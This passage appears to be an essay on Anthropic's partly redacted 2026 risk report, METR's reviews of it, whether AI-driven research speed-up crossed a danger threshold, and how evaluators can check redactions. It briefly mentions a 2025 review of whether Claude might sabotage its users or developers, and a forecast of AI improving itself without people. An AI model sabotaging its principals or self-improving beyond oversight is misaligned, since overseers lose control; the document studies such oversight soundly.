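One omission is harder to defend in this way. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

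The difference mattered because Anthropic had treated a sustained doubling as one of the signs that its models were crossing a danger threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with METR's later figures, it is hard to tell whether they had. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, an overall speed-up of 1.9 includes about 1.7 from AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and the top of METR's interval, 2.8, would include about 2.4.

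The omitted words, "it seems plausible", could not have helped a rival build anything, so neither danger to the public nor a wish to hold competitors back explains the omission. A company advertising with frightening claims would have chosen the larger number, so the omission also counts somewhat against the theory that Anthropic exaggerates to win attention. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid the duties that come with the threshold, or its staff may have simplified an uncertain estimate clumsily. On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

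### How much a trusted evaluator can settle

METR's access partly solves the problem, because readers who can't see the evidence can rely on someone who has. Suppose an evaluator who reads only public documents would endorse 90% of a company's true claims and 60% of its false ones. An endorsement would then raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 60%. If full access lets the evaluator endorse only 15% of the false claims, an endorsement would raise it to 86%.

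This depends on the evaluator being willing to disagree in public, as METR has been. METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report and found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It published its later criticisms too. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's November reports, but METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material.

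An evaluator can still be wrong, and redaction makes mistakes harder to find. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts might have interpreted it differently. People are already drawing large conclusions from the result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests, from a simple extrapolation, that AI might be improving itself without people in less than a year.

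METR's main conclusions also concern how fast Anthropic is moving and how dangerous that is, not why the company withheld the evidence. An evaluator could help answer that question too. For a 2025 report on whether Claude might sabotage its users or developers, Anthropic showed METR drafts with and without the redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Someone with both versions can check each deletion against the reason given for it. The February 2026 report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, but METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

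Such a check could distinguish the two motives when a passage is dangerous or commercially valuable but not both. Information about profit margins and customers' complaints would help a competitor sell its products but would do little to speed up its research. If an evaluator reported that Anthropic had removed 40 passages to avoid accelerating other developers, and that 15 of them were about prices and customers, readers would know, without seeing the passages, that the stated reason didn't apply to those 15.
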